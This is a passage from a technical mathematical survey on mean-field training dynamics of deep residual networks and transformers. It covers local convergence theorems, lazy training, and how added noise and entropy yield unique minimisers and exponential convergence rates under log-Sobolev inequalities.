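A convenient starting point, which practitioners know as FixUp initialisation, sets u = 0 for every neuron and draws only the inner parameters at random. The network then starts as the identity map, so its kernel matrix is the same at every depth and depends only on the inputs. For σ = cos in d dimensions, Barboni and colleagues work out two cases, assuming that the closest two inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart:

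| Initial density of w, up to a factor | Sufficient initial loss |
|---|---|
| (1 + \|w\|²)^(−d/2−β), with β > 2 | L(η₀) < Cn^(−3−6β/d) |
| Gaussian | L(η₀) < Ce^(−C′n^(2/d)) |

The Gaussian does worse because it contains very few neurons with large w, which are the ones that distinguish nearby inputs. The condition is severe even for the heavy-tailed law. For d = 12 and β close to 2, the bound is about Cn^(−4), or C·10^(−12) for 1,000 examples. The assumed separation suits evenly spread inputs. If n inputs are drawn independently, the closest of the roughly n²/2 pairs is typically only about n^(−2/d) apart, which makes both conditions stricter.

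Barboni and colleagues report no experiments testing how small the initial loss must be in practice, but they point out that one could compute the smallest eigenvalue during training. If it stays above a fixed positive number and the second moment stays bounded, the exponential decay follows without any condition on the initial loss.

### Rescaling the output, and the lazy regime

With FixUp initialisation, the initial loss is the average of ½|x − y|², where x is the input and y the target. No choice of inner parameters can lower it, so the theorem applies directly only if the targets almost equal the inputs. Barboni and colleagues change the architecture to avoid this restriction. They append zeros to each input, one for every coordinate of the target, read the output from these extra coordinates, and multiply it by a factor α. The initial output is then zero and the initial loss does not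 depend on α, while the constant c grows like α². For any data set with λ₀ > 0, a large enough α therefore guarantees convergence to zero loss.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach used the same rescaling in their study of lazy training, in which the parameters barely move. The parameters barely move here too, because the length bound 2√(L(η₀)/c) shrinks like 1/α. The rescaling guarantees zero loss by letting the network fit the data with almost fixed features.

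This is the main objection to the local theorem, and it applies to some extent even without rescaling. The proof keeps the flow in a region where the entries of the kernel matrix, averaged over depth, change by at most about λ₀/(2n). Barboni and colleagues acknowledge that, because they use only the gradient in the outer weights, they cannot say how the inner parameters evolve or ensure that training escapes the kernel regime. Their 2024 talk lists feature learning as an open problem.

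The flow does train the inner parameters, whereas Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2022) kept them fixed. The model also keeps the mean-field factor 1/N, so infinite width alone does not make a layer lazy. The laziness comes from the restriction on the initial loss.

The product example shows roughly how much movement the restriction allows. If the initial law is again that of independent Gaussians with equal variance, the distance between the initial and final laws is 47% of √S₀, the initial distance from the origin, for variance 1, 24% at the threshold variance 2, and 0.5% for variance 100. So the local theorem covers some flows in which the neurons move appreciably, but in this example it does not cover those in which they move most.

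### Deep transformers

Barboni and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of the same form for deep transformers made of attention layers. Training example j now consists of a token measure ρ^j and an input token whose final position determines the loss. The value matrix V plays the role of the outer weight u, because the velocity a head gives a token is linear in V.

A convenient way to write this velocity uses the *log-sum-exp function* of the tokens,

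g_j(ξ) = ln ∫ e^(ξ·y) dρ^j(y).

The gradient ∇g_j(ξ) is the attention-weighted average of the tokens for the query ξ. A head with parameters (Q, q, V) therefore moves a token at x with velocity V∇g_j(Qx + q).

The costate of example j is a vector-valued measure on its tokens, so the kernel is now a quadratic form on families (m¹, …, mⁿ) of such measures. Let λ_s be the smallest value of this form at depth s on families of total size 1, where the size of each mʲ is its total variation. Let λ₀ be the integral of λ_s over depth at the initial law η₀. As before, if L(η₀) < Cλ₀³/n³, the flow converges to a law with zero loss at the rate e^(−Cλ₀t/n).

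If V = 0 at the start, the tokens do not move through the network, and the kernel depends only on the training tokens and the law of (Q, q). It is *injective* if no nonzero family of measures satisfies

Σ_j ∫ ∇g_j(Qx + q) ⊗ dmʲ(x) = 0 for every head,

where ⊗ forms a matrix from two vectors. An error signal of this kind would be invisible to every value matrix.

Barboni and colleagues reduce this condition to one on the functions g_j. They assume that the heads cover all values of q and a neighbourhood of Q = 0. The kernel is then injective if g₁, …, gₙ are *linearly independent modulo affine functions*, meaning that Σ C_j g_j is affine only if every C_j is zero. The converse also holds if all the token sets share at least two points.

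A one-dimensional example shows why affine functions matter. The first sequence has tokens at 0, 1 and 2, and the second has tokens at 1, 2 and 3, all with equal weights. Shifting the tokens by 1 adds ξ to the log-sum-exp function, so g₂ − g₁ is affine, and ∇g₂ = ∇g₁ + 1 for every query. The velocities that each head gives the tokens at 1 and 2 therefore differ by the same amount in both sequences. If the targets require this difference to vary between the sequences, no change in this layer's value matrices can begin to produce that variation.

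To prove that independence is sufficient, Barboni and colleagues suppose that some family of measures cancels for every head. They choose heads whose queries all point along one unit vector e, so that

Qx + q = (r c·x + s′)e

for a unit vector c and numbers r and s′. Differentiating in r brings out a factor c·x together with a derivative in s′, and integrating over s′ removes that derivative. Repeating this k times and setting r = 0 leaves a combination of the g_j whose coefficients are the moments ∫(c·x)^k dmʲ. This combination has to be affine, so independence makes every coefficient zero. That holds for every k and every direction c, and on a bounded set these moments determine the measure, so every mʲ is zero.

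### Which token distributions qualify

Finite token sequences, each with at least two distinct tokens, have independent log-sum-exp functions if no difference between two tokens in one sequence equals a difference between two tokens in another. The condition on differences holds with probability one if the tokens are drawn independently from a distribution with a density. In text, two sentences that share two words can violate it if the words have the same vectors in both, but their log-sum-exp functions may still be independent because the condition is not necessary.

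Barboni and colleagues also verify independence for several continuous families:

- uniform distributions on centred cubes of different sizes
- symmetric Laplace distributions whose variances differ along some direction
- equal mixtures of two Gaussians centred at ae and −ae, with a different a > 0 for each example

Only the cubes satisfy the assumptions of the training theorem, which requires the tokens to lie in a bounded region. For a Laplace distribution, the integral that defines attention even diverges when the query is large.

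Independence fails for a sequence with a single token, because its log-sum-exp function is affine. It fails for Gaussians with a common covariance, because their log-sum-exp functions differ only by affine terms. It also fails if one token measure is the law of the sum of independent tokens from two others, because its log-sum-exp function is then the sum of theirs. Independence can therefore fail even when no two sequences share a token.

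Injectivity does not always make λ₀ positive. For two tokens x and y of one sequence, the measure with mass 1/2 on x and −1/2 on y, both in the same direction, has size 1. The kernel's value on this measure is a quarter of the average of |∇g(Qx + q) − ∇g(Qy + q)|² over the heads, which is at most a constant times |x − y|². If the bounded token set is infinite, it contains distinct tokens arbitrarily close together, so λ₀ = 0 and no initial loss satisfies the theorem's condition. Injectivity and λ_s > 0 are equivalent only for finitely many tokens, though Barboni and colleagues treat them as equivalent in general. Uniform distributions on cubes therefore give injective kernels to which the convergence theorem does not apply.

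With finitely many tokens, λ₀ is at most of order δ², where δ is the smallest distance between two distinct tokens of one sequence. The permitted initial loss is then at most of order δ⁶/n³. Near the output, the costate stays concentrated on the input token, so a proof that used only the last layers might avoid this dependence on the other tokens.

The number of heads also matters. Each head adds at most d, the dimension of the token vectors, to the rank of the kernel matrix. The size of this matrix is the number of distinct tokens in each example, summed over all examples. For 1,000 sequences of 100 distinct tokens each and d = 100, a layer needs at least 1,000 heads for λ_s to be positive. The theorem also doesn't cover causal masking, which language models use to stop a token from attending to later ones. Barboni and colleagues expect that case to be substantially harder.

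### Convergence without a small initial loss

Isobe's theorem does not require a small initial loss, but it guarantees only that the limit is a critical point of the penalised objective J. In 2024, Barboni and colleagues described this limit as a global minimiser, but the current version of Isobe's paper explicitly makes no such claim.

The conditional theorems of Lu, Ding and their co-authors cannot fill this gap, because they concern minimisers of L, and a fixed penalty changes which laws are critical. If a critical point of J had L = 0, then for a smooth nonnegative loss all costates would be zero and the gradient of J at a neuron θ would be εθ, so every parameter would have to be zero. Except in that case, Isobe's flow ends with a positive training loss, whereas the local theorem guarantees zero loss.

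The two theorems also suit different kinds of layers. Isobe's parameter-Hessian condition draws all neurons in a layer towards a single point. The tangent-kernel matrix of such a layer has rank at most the number of parameters in one neuron, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero when there are more training examples than parameters per neuron. The local theorem requires a layer whose neurons stay diverse enough to distinguish every training example. Neither theorem covers a wide residual network that starts far from zero loss and learns diverse features. In their talk, Barboni and colleagues list general global convergence as an open problem.

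## Training with noise: entropy makes the minimiser unique and reachable

Without noise, training can stop at a law that is not a minimiser, because it leaves parts of parameter space empty and nothing moves where there are no neurons. Noise in the updates spreads neurons over the whole space. The usual scheme follows each gradient step of length h with a random displacement,

uᵢ ← uᵢ − h∇F′(μ_N)(uᵢ) + √(2τh) zᵢ,

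where zᵢ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and τ > 0 is the *noise level*. Estimating gradients from a few examples also produces noise, but by the result of Mei and colleagues it disappears as the steps shrink. The noise here survives the limit because its size is proportional to √h, not h. Jabir, Šiška and Szpruch (2019), in *Mean-Field Neural ODEs via Relaxed Optimal Control*, use it to model the randomness of ordinary training, and note that differentially private training adds Gaussian noise on purpose.

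### How noise becomes entropy

For small steps and many neurons, the parameter law follows

∂ₜμₜ = div(μₜ∇F′(μₜ)) + τΔμₜ.

This is the *mean-field Langevin dynamics*. The last term describes diffusion, as in the heat equation. Since Δμ = div(μ∇ln μ), the equation is also a continuity equation with velocity

vₜ = −∇(F′(μₜ) + τ ln μₜ).

Up to a constant, ln μ is the first variation of H(μ) = ∫μ ln μ du, the negative of the entropy. So the noisy flow is the Wasserstein gradient flow of

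F_τ(μ) = F(μ) + τH(μ).

H is large for concentrated laws. Halving the width of a uniform law on an interval raises H by ln 2, and a law with atoms has H = ∞. The law of a finite network has atoms, so training one gives a curve of maximal slope only without noise. H also has no lower bound, because neurons could spread out forever. In this section F therefore includes a weight penalty such as ½ε∫|u|² dμ.

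Existence is no harder than before. H is displacement convex, so adding τH to a λ-convex loss keeps it λ-convex.

### Why only one critical point remains

The function s ln s is strictly convex, so H is strictly convex under mixing. If F is convex under mixing, as it is for a shallow network with a convex loss, then F_τ is strictly convex and has at most one minimiser.

At a critical law the velocity vanishes wherever there is mass. Diffusion makes the density positive everywhere, so F′(μ) + τ ln μ must be constant on the whole parameter space. Solving for μ gives the *Gibbs form*

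μ = e^(−F′(μ)/τ)/Z,

where Z makes the total mass 1. This is a fixed-point equation, because μ also appears on the right. Conversely, if the first variation of F_τ at μ is constant, convexity gives F_τ(ν) ≥ F_τ(μ) for every law ν. Every critical point is therefore the global minimiser μ*, with no need for the escape argument.

The product example shows the difference. With the penalty and noise, the output m = ∫wθ dμ and S = ∫(w² + θ²) dμ obey

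dm/dt = (1 − m)S − 2εm and dS/dt = 4(1 − m)m − 2εS + 4τ.

Without noise, a flow that starts with all neurons at (0, 0) stays there. Noise makes S start growing immediately, at rate 4τ, and then m grows too. For ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the law tends to a Gaussian with m ≈ 0.905, and F falls from 0.5 to 0.100, close to its minimum of 0.095.

### An exponential rate from the entropy sandwich

The rate depends on how the *relative entropy* and the *relative Fisher information* of two laws compare:

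H(μ|ν) = ∫ ln(μ/ν) dμ and I(μ|ν) = ∫ |∇ln(μ/ν)|² dμ.

A law ν satisfies a *log-Sobolev inequality* with constant ρ > 0 if H(μ|ν) ≤ I(μ|ν)/(2ρ) for every μ. Mielke and Zhu (2025) explain in *Hellinger-Kantorovich Gradient Flows* that this is a PL inequality for the relative entropy.

If the neurons do not interact, so that F(μ) = ∫V dμ for a fixed function V, the gap F_τ(μ) − F_τ(μ*) is exactly τH(μ|μ*) and the squared slope is τ²I(μ|μ*). The log-Sobolev inequality for μ* then gives exponential convergence at once. In a network, however, F′(μ) changes as μ moves, and the slope compares μ with a moving target. Two papers solved this problem independently with the same idea: Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. The moving target is the *proximal Gibbs law*

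ν_μ = e^(−F′(μ)/τ)/Z(μ),

to which the neurons would tend if the first variation were frozen at its current value. The squared slope of F_τ at μ is τ²I(μ|ν_μ), and the gap satisfies the *entropy sandwich*

τH(μ|μ*) ≤ F_τ(μ) − F_τ(μ*) ≤ τH(μ|ν_μ).

For the upper bound, convexity gives F(μ) − F(μ*) ≤ ∫F′(μ) d(μ − μ*). Adding the entropies and replacing F′(μ) by −τ ln ν_μ, up to a constant, turns this into

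F_τ(μ) − F_τ(μ*) ≤ τH(μ|ν_μ) − τH(μ*|ν_μ),

and the last term is not positive because relative entropy is never negative. The lower bound follows in the same way from convexity at μ*.

Suppose now that every proximal Gibbs law satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with the same ρ. Along the flow,

d/dt (F_τ(μₜ) − F_τ(μ*)) = −τ²I(μₜ|ν_μₜ) ≤ −2ρτ²H(μₜ|ν_μₜ) ≤ −2ρτ(F_τ(μₜ) − F_τ(μ*)).

The gap therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−2ρτt) from any initial law μ₀ with F_τ(μ₀) finite. The lower bound in the sandwich inequality gives the same decay for the relative entropy to μ*, and Talagrand's inequality extends it to W2². So the flow converges to the global minimiser of F_τ.

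Nitanda and colleagues also show that, for a finite data set, τH(μ|ν_μ) is the duality gap of the training problem. One can estimate this gap during training to bound the distance to the optimum without knowing μ*.

### How the constant collapses

Chizat recalls two standard tests for a log-Sobolev inequality. By the Bakry–Émery criterion, a law with density proportional to e^(−V) satisfies the inequality with constant ρ if every eigenvalue of the Hessian of V is at least ρ. By the Holley–Stroock criterion, adding a bounded function ψ to V reduces the constant by at most a factor of e^(sup ψ − inf ψ).

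Let the penalty be ½ε|u|² and suppose that the rest of F′(μ) always lies between −B and B. The penalty alone gives a Gaussian with ρ = ε/τ. The rest, divided by τ, varies by at most 2B/τ, so

ρ ≥ (ε/τ)e^(−2B/τ), and the guaranteed rate is 2ρτ = 2εe^(−2B/τ).

With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is guaranteed to fall by a factor of e within time 37 if τ = 1, but within time 2.4 billion if τ = 0.1. Nitanda and colleagues obtain the same exponential dependence on 1/τ for neural networks.

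The bound B also excludes the usual neuron wφ(θ) unless w is bounded or truncated. In the product example with ε = 0.1, the proximal Gibbs law does not exist at the start, because e^(−F′(μ)/τ) has an infinite integral when m = 0. The flow still converges, so a uniform log-Sobolev inequality is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

### A double well at two noise levels

Is the exponential loss real, or does it come from a crude estimate? Mielke and Zhu picture two particles in an asymmetric double well, where plain transport leaves a particle stuck in the shallower well. A version that can be computed uses neurons with one parameter u, no interaction, and

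F(μ) = ∫V dμ, with V(u) = u⁴/4 − u³/3 − u² + 8/3.

V has its minimum 0 at u = 2 and a local minimum 2.25 at u = −1. It rises to 2.67 between them, at u = 0, so a neuron has to climb a barrier of height 5/12 to leave the left well. If all neurons start at −1, the flow without noise never moves.

The noisy flow tends to the Gibbs law, with density proportional to e^(−V/τ). Almost all of its mass lies near u = 2, where V is close to a parabola, and the average of V there is about τ/2. This is the bias. The mean time for a neuron to get from −1 to 2 is

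T = (1/τ) ∫ e^(V(y)/τ) ∫ e^(−V(z)/τ) dz dy,

with z running from −∞ to y and y from −1 to 2. For small τ it grows like e^(5/(12τ)). The share of neurons still in the left well at time t is about e^(−t/T), which gives the following values of F:

| Noise level | Mean crossing time | F at time 1,000 | F at time 100,000 | Limit of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.05 | about 11,000 | 2.08 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
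| 0.1 | about 180 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

Halving the noise halves the bias but makes the crossing take about 60 times as long. The lower noise level gives the smaller loss only after time of about 49,000.

A log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ would make the misplaced share decay at least as fast as e^(−ρτt), so ρτ cannot exceed 1/T. Hence ρ must be below about 0.056 for τ = 0.1 and below 0.0018 for τ = 0.05. For this loss, a better proof could not remove the exponential dependence.

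One could lower the noise gradually, which is called *annealing*. Chizat proves that if ρ is at least a constant times e^(−a/τ) and the noise level at time t is b/ln t for some b > a, then F(μₜ) tends to the minimum of F itself, without the entropy. This schedule is very slow. In the double well, a is the barrier height 5/12, and with b = ½ the noise level reaches 0.05 at time 22,000 but does not reach 0.01 until time 5 · 10²¹.

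The bias is similar in size in general. For a single well with k parameters and positive curvature in every direction, it is about kτ/2. For smooth convex losses on a torus, Chizat, Colombo and Fernández-Real (2025) prove a bound of order τ ln(1/τ) in *Convergence of drift-diffusion PDEs arising as Wasserstein gradient flows of convex functions*. They do this by blurring a minimiser of F with a Gaussian of width √τ, which raises F by order τ and makes H at most of order ln(1/τ). They also propose adding a term that cancels most of the entropy. The bias is then of order τ² if F has a smooth enough minimiser, but they guarantee convergence only at a rate of order 1/t.

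### How diffusion reconciles transport with mixing

The same paper shows more directly why noise lets a flow that moves mass benefit from convexity under mixing. On a torus of volume 1, suppose that the densities of μₜ and μ* stay between two constants a > 0 and b. Write F_τ′(μ) for F′(μ) + τ ln μ, g for the gap F_τ(μ) − F_τ(μ*), and ‖·‖ for the root mean square over the torus, with every point counted equally. Then

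g ≤ ∫F_τ′(μ) d(μ − μ*) ≤ 2b‖F_τ′(μ) − its average‖ ≤ (b/π)‖∇F_τ′(μ)‖ ≤ (b/(π√a)) |∂F_τ|(μ).

The opening step is convexity under mixing, and the next is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The *Poincaré inequality*, which bounds a function's variation by its gradient, then brings in the gradient that drives transport. The last step needs a > 0, because the metric slope counts the gradient only where there are neurons. Since g falls at the rate |∂F_τ|²,

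dg/dt ≤ −(π²a/b²)g²,

and the gap is at most of order 1/t.

Earlier results for noiseless flows relied on assuming such density bounds or deriving them from a special kernel, but here they follow from diffusion. If the gradient of F′(μ) never exceeds L, then after time τ/(4L²) the density lies between constants that depend only on L/τ and the dimension k. The lower constant contains the factor e^(−(3/8)(L/τ)²k), which is e^(−375) for L/τ = 10 and k = 10, so the rate is mainly of theoretical interest when the noise is small.

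The argument requires F_τ to be convex under mixing, but not F. Chizat and colleagues define the critical noise level τ_c as the smallest one at which F_τ is convex. Their results are:

- On the torus, the gap is of order 1/t for τ = τ_c. For τ > τ_c it decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to τ − τ_c if L/τ stays fixed.
- On the whole space, it is of order 1/t for τ = τ_c and decays faster than any power of t for τ > τ_c.

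On the whole space, the result assumes that the initial law is sub-Gaussian and that F′(μ) is a quadratic penalty plus a function with bounded gradient. The proof bounds the density between two Gaussians, but it does not give an exponential rate because their widths differ slightly. If F is convex, then τ_c = 0 and the log-Sobolev theorem already gives exponential convergence under the same assumption on F′, so the result is useful mainly for losses that are not convex. On a torus of diameter D, if ∇F′(μ)(u) is L-Lipschitz in u and μ, with changes in μ measured by mean displacement, then τ_c is at most LD², so enough noise makes any such loss convex.

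### How many neurons are enough at all times

Without noise, the bound on the distance between a finite network and the infinitely wide one grows exponentially with training time. In the product example, the two can end with different losses. Noise makes the effect of small errors in the network's initial law fade during training.

This can be computed exactly when each neuron outputs its own parameter u, the target is 1 and the penalty is ½ε|u|². Averaging over N neurons divides the variance of the noise by N, so their mean m obeys

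dm = (1 − (1 + ε)m) dt + √(2τ/N) dB,

where B is a Brownian motion. The variance of m never exceeds the larger of its initial value and τ/((1 + ε)N). With N = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the second value is 0.00009, however long training lasts.

Several papers prove similar results for losses that are convex under mixing. According to *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu established an error of order 1/N uniformly in time. *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2023) also accounts for finite step sizes and stochastic gradients, assuming a log-Sobolev inequality for the proximal Gibbs law of any N neurons. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) bounds the Fisher information of the N-neuron system from below by a multiple of its gap, up to an error of order 1/N, so the gap shrinks exponentially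 until it is of order 1/N. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) requires the initial law only to be sub-Gaussian, because under its assumptions the limiting flow satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality after some finite time.

One can also treat the N neurons as a single point with Nk coordinates, whose stationary law has density proportional to exp(−NF(μ_N)/τ). Assuming convexity under mixing and some further smoothness and structure, *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2024) proves a log-Sobolev inequality for this law with a constant that does not depend on N, so convergence does not slow down as the network gets wider. *Equivalence between N-particle log-Sobolev inequalities and non-linear Łojasiewicz inequalities* (2026) relates such bounds, for a class of mean-field systems, to Łojasiewicz inequalities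 for the limiting functional.

### When convexity under mixing fails

Without this convexity, F_τ can have several critical points even though the noise is positive. Take neurons on a circle of length 1 that attract each other, with noise level 1 and energy

H(μ) − ½κ∬cos(2π(u − u′)) dμ(u) dμ(u′).

The uniform law is critical for every κ. For κ > 2 it is no longer a minimiser, and new critical laws appear, each concentrated around a centre c. For κ = 3 their density is proportional to exp(2.17 cos(2π(u − c))). Since c is arbitrary, these laws form a continuum, along which a flow might drift.

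Choi, Jeong and Seo (2025), in *Wasserstein-Łojasiewicz Inequalities and Asymptotics of McKean-Vlasov Equation*, rule this out. They study the energy

H(μ) + ∫V dμ + ½∬W(u − u′) dμ(u) dμ(u′)

on a torus, whose gradient flow is the *McKean–Vlasov equation*. V and W must be analytic, except that W may be as singular at zero as the Coulomb kernel. They assume no convexity and no log-Sobolev inequality. Around each stationary density they prove a Łojasiewicz inequality, which holds for densities that are close together with their first derivatives. Every flow whose density stays bounded in a suitable average sense then converges to a single stationary density, exponentially or at a power of t depending on the exponent.

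The entropy is what makes this possible. At a stationary density μ*, a perturbation h changes the energy to second order by

½∫h²/μ* du + ½∬W(u − u′)h(u)h(u′) du du′.

The first term is positive in every direction, and the second is compact when W is regular. Isobe needed the parameter-Hessian condition to get this combination for noiseless deep networks.

The limit need not be a minimiser. In the example on the circle, a flow that starts at the uniform law stays there for every κ. Boundedness follows automatically when W is regular, but strong singular attraction can concentrate mass at a point in finite time. The theorem covers few neural networks directly. The squared loss of a shallow network has the form of this energy, but its kernel E[Φ(u)Φ(u′)] usually does not depend only on u − u′, and its parameters do not lie on a torus.

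### Deep networks

The loss L of a deep network is not convex under mixing, so adding entropy does not automatically give a unique minimiser. Jabir and colleagues add to L the relative entropy of each layer's law with respect to a fixed prior law, averaged over depth and multiplied by τ. If the prior is Gaussian, this amounts to adding the usual entropy plus a penalty ½ε|θ|², where ε is τ divided by the variance of the prior.

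Let K be a constant such that ∇L[η](s, θ) changes by at most K(|θ − θ̃| + D(η, ζ)) when θ̃ replaces θ and the layerwise law ζ replaces η. Their theorem states that if ε > 2K, the regularised objective has exactly one minimiser η*, and

D(ηₜ, η*)² ≤ e^(−(2ε − 4K)t) D(η₀, η*)².

To see why, run two networks with the same random displacements. The noise cancels in the difference between corresponding neurons, so

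d|θ − θ̃|²/dt ≤ −2ε|θ − θ̃|² + 2K|θ − θ̃|(|θ − θ̃| + D),

and averaging over neurons and depth gives the rate. The contraction comes entirely from the penalty. The noise only keeps the neurons of a layer from collapsing to a single point, as they do under Isobe's condition.

The requirement ε > 2K is severe. In the earlier deep network that adds up its parameters, with target 1, the gradient of L is M − 1, where M is the mean parameter, so K = 1. The noisy flow converges for every ε > 0, and the output tends to 1/(1 + ε), but the theorem applies only for ε > 2, where this limit is less than a third of the target. Jabir and colleagues compare such a strong prior to the lazy regime.

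In return, they obtain bounds that hold at all training times. If regularisation is strong enough, the mean squared distance between a neuron and its counterpart in the ideal network with infinite width and data is at most a constant times (1/N + 1/n), where N is the number of neurons per layer and n is the number of training examples. The constant does not depend on the number of inputs or parameters.

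Daudin and Delarue (2025), in *Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs*, allow any positive noise level, but their PL inequality is local. They show that, for an open and dense set of pairs of starting depth and joint input-label distribution, the regularised objective has a unique global minimiser, with positive curvature in every direction, and satisfies the inequality near it. For the standard block uσ(w·x + b), with σ = tanh for example, the prior must decay at least as fast as e^(−c|θ|⁴) for some c > 0, which excludes ordinary weight decay.

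The uniqueness proof uses the Gibbs form of each layer. If two minimisers have the same law at the starting depth, their averages of costate times v(x, θ) must agree there for every θ, up to a constant. Different error signals give averages that differ by more than a constant, so the costates agree there too. The features and costates then solve the same equations from the same starting values, so the two minimisers coincide at every depth. Cutting a thin slice off the start of an optimal network leaves a shortened problem whose inputs are the features leaving the slice. If this problem had another minimiser, attaching the slice to it would give a second minimiser of the original problem with the same law at the starting depth, contradicting the first part of the proof. Therefore, arbitrarily close to any pair, there is a pair with a unique minimiser.

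Daudin and Delarue expect training to converge exponentially if it starts close enough to this minimiser, but they leave the full proof to future work. Their argument does not establish how close the start must be, and its constants worsen as the noise level tends to zero.
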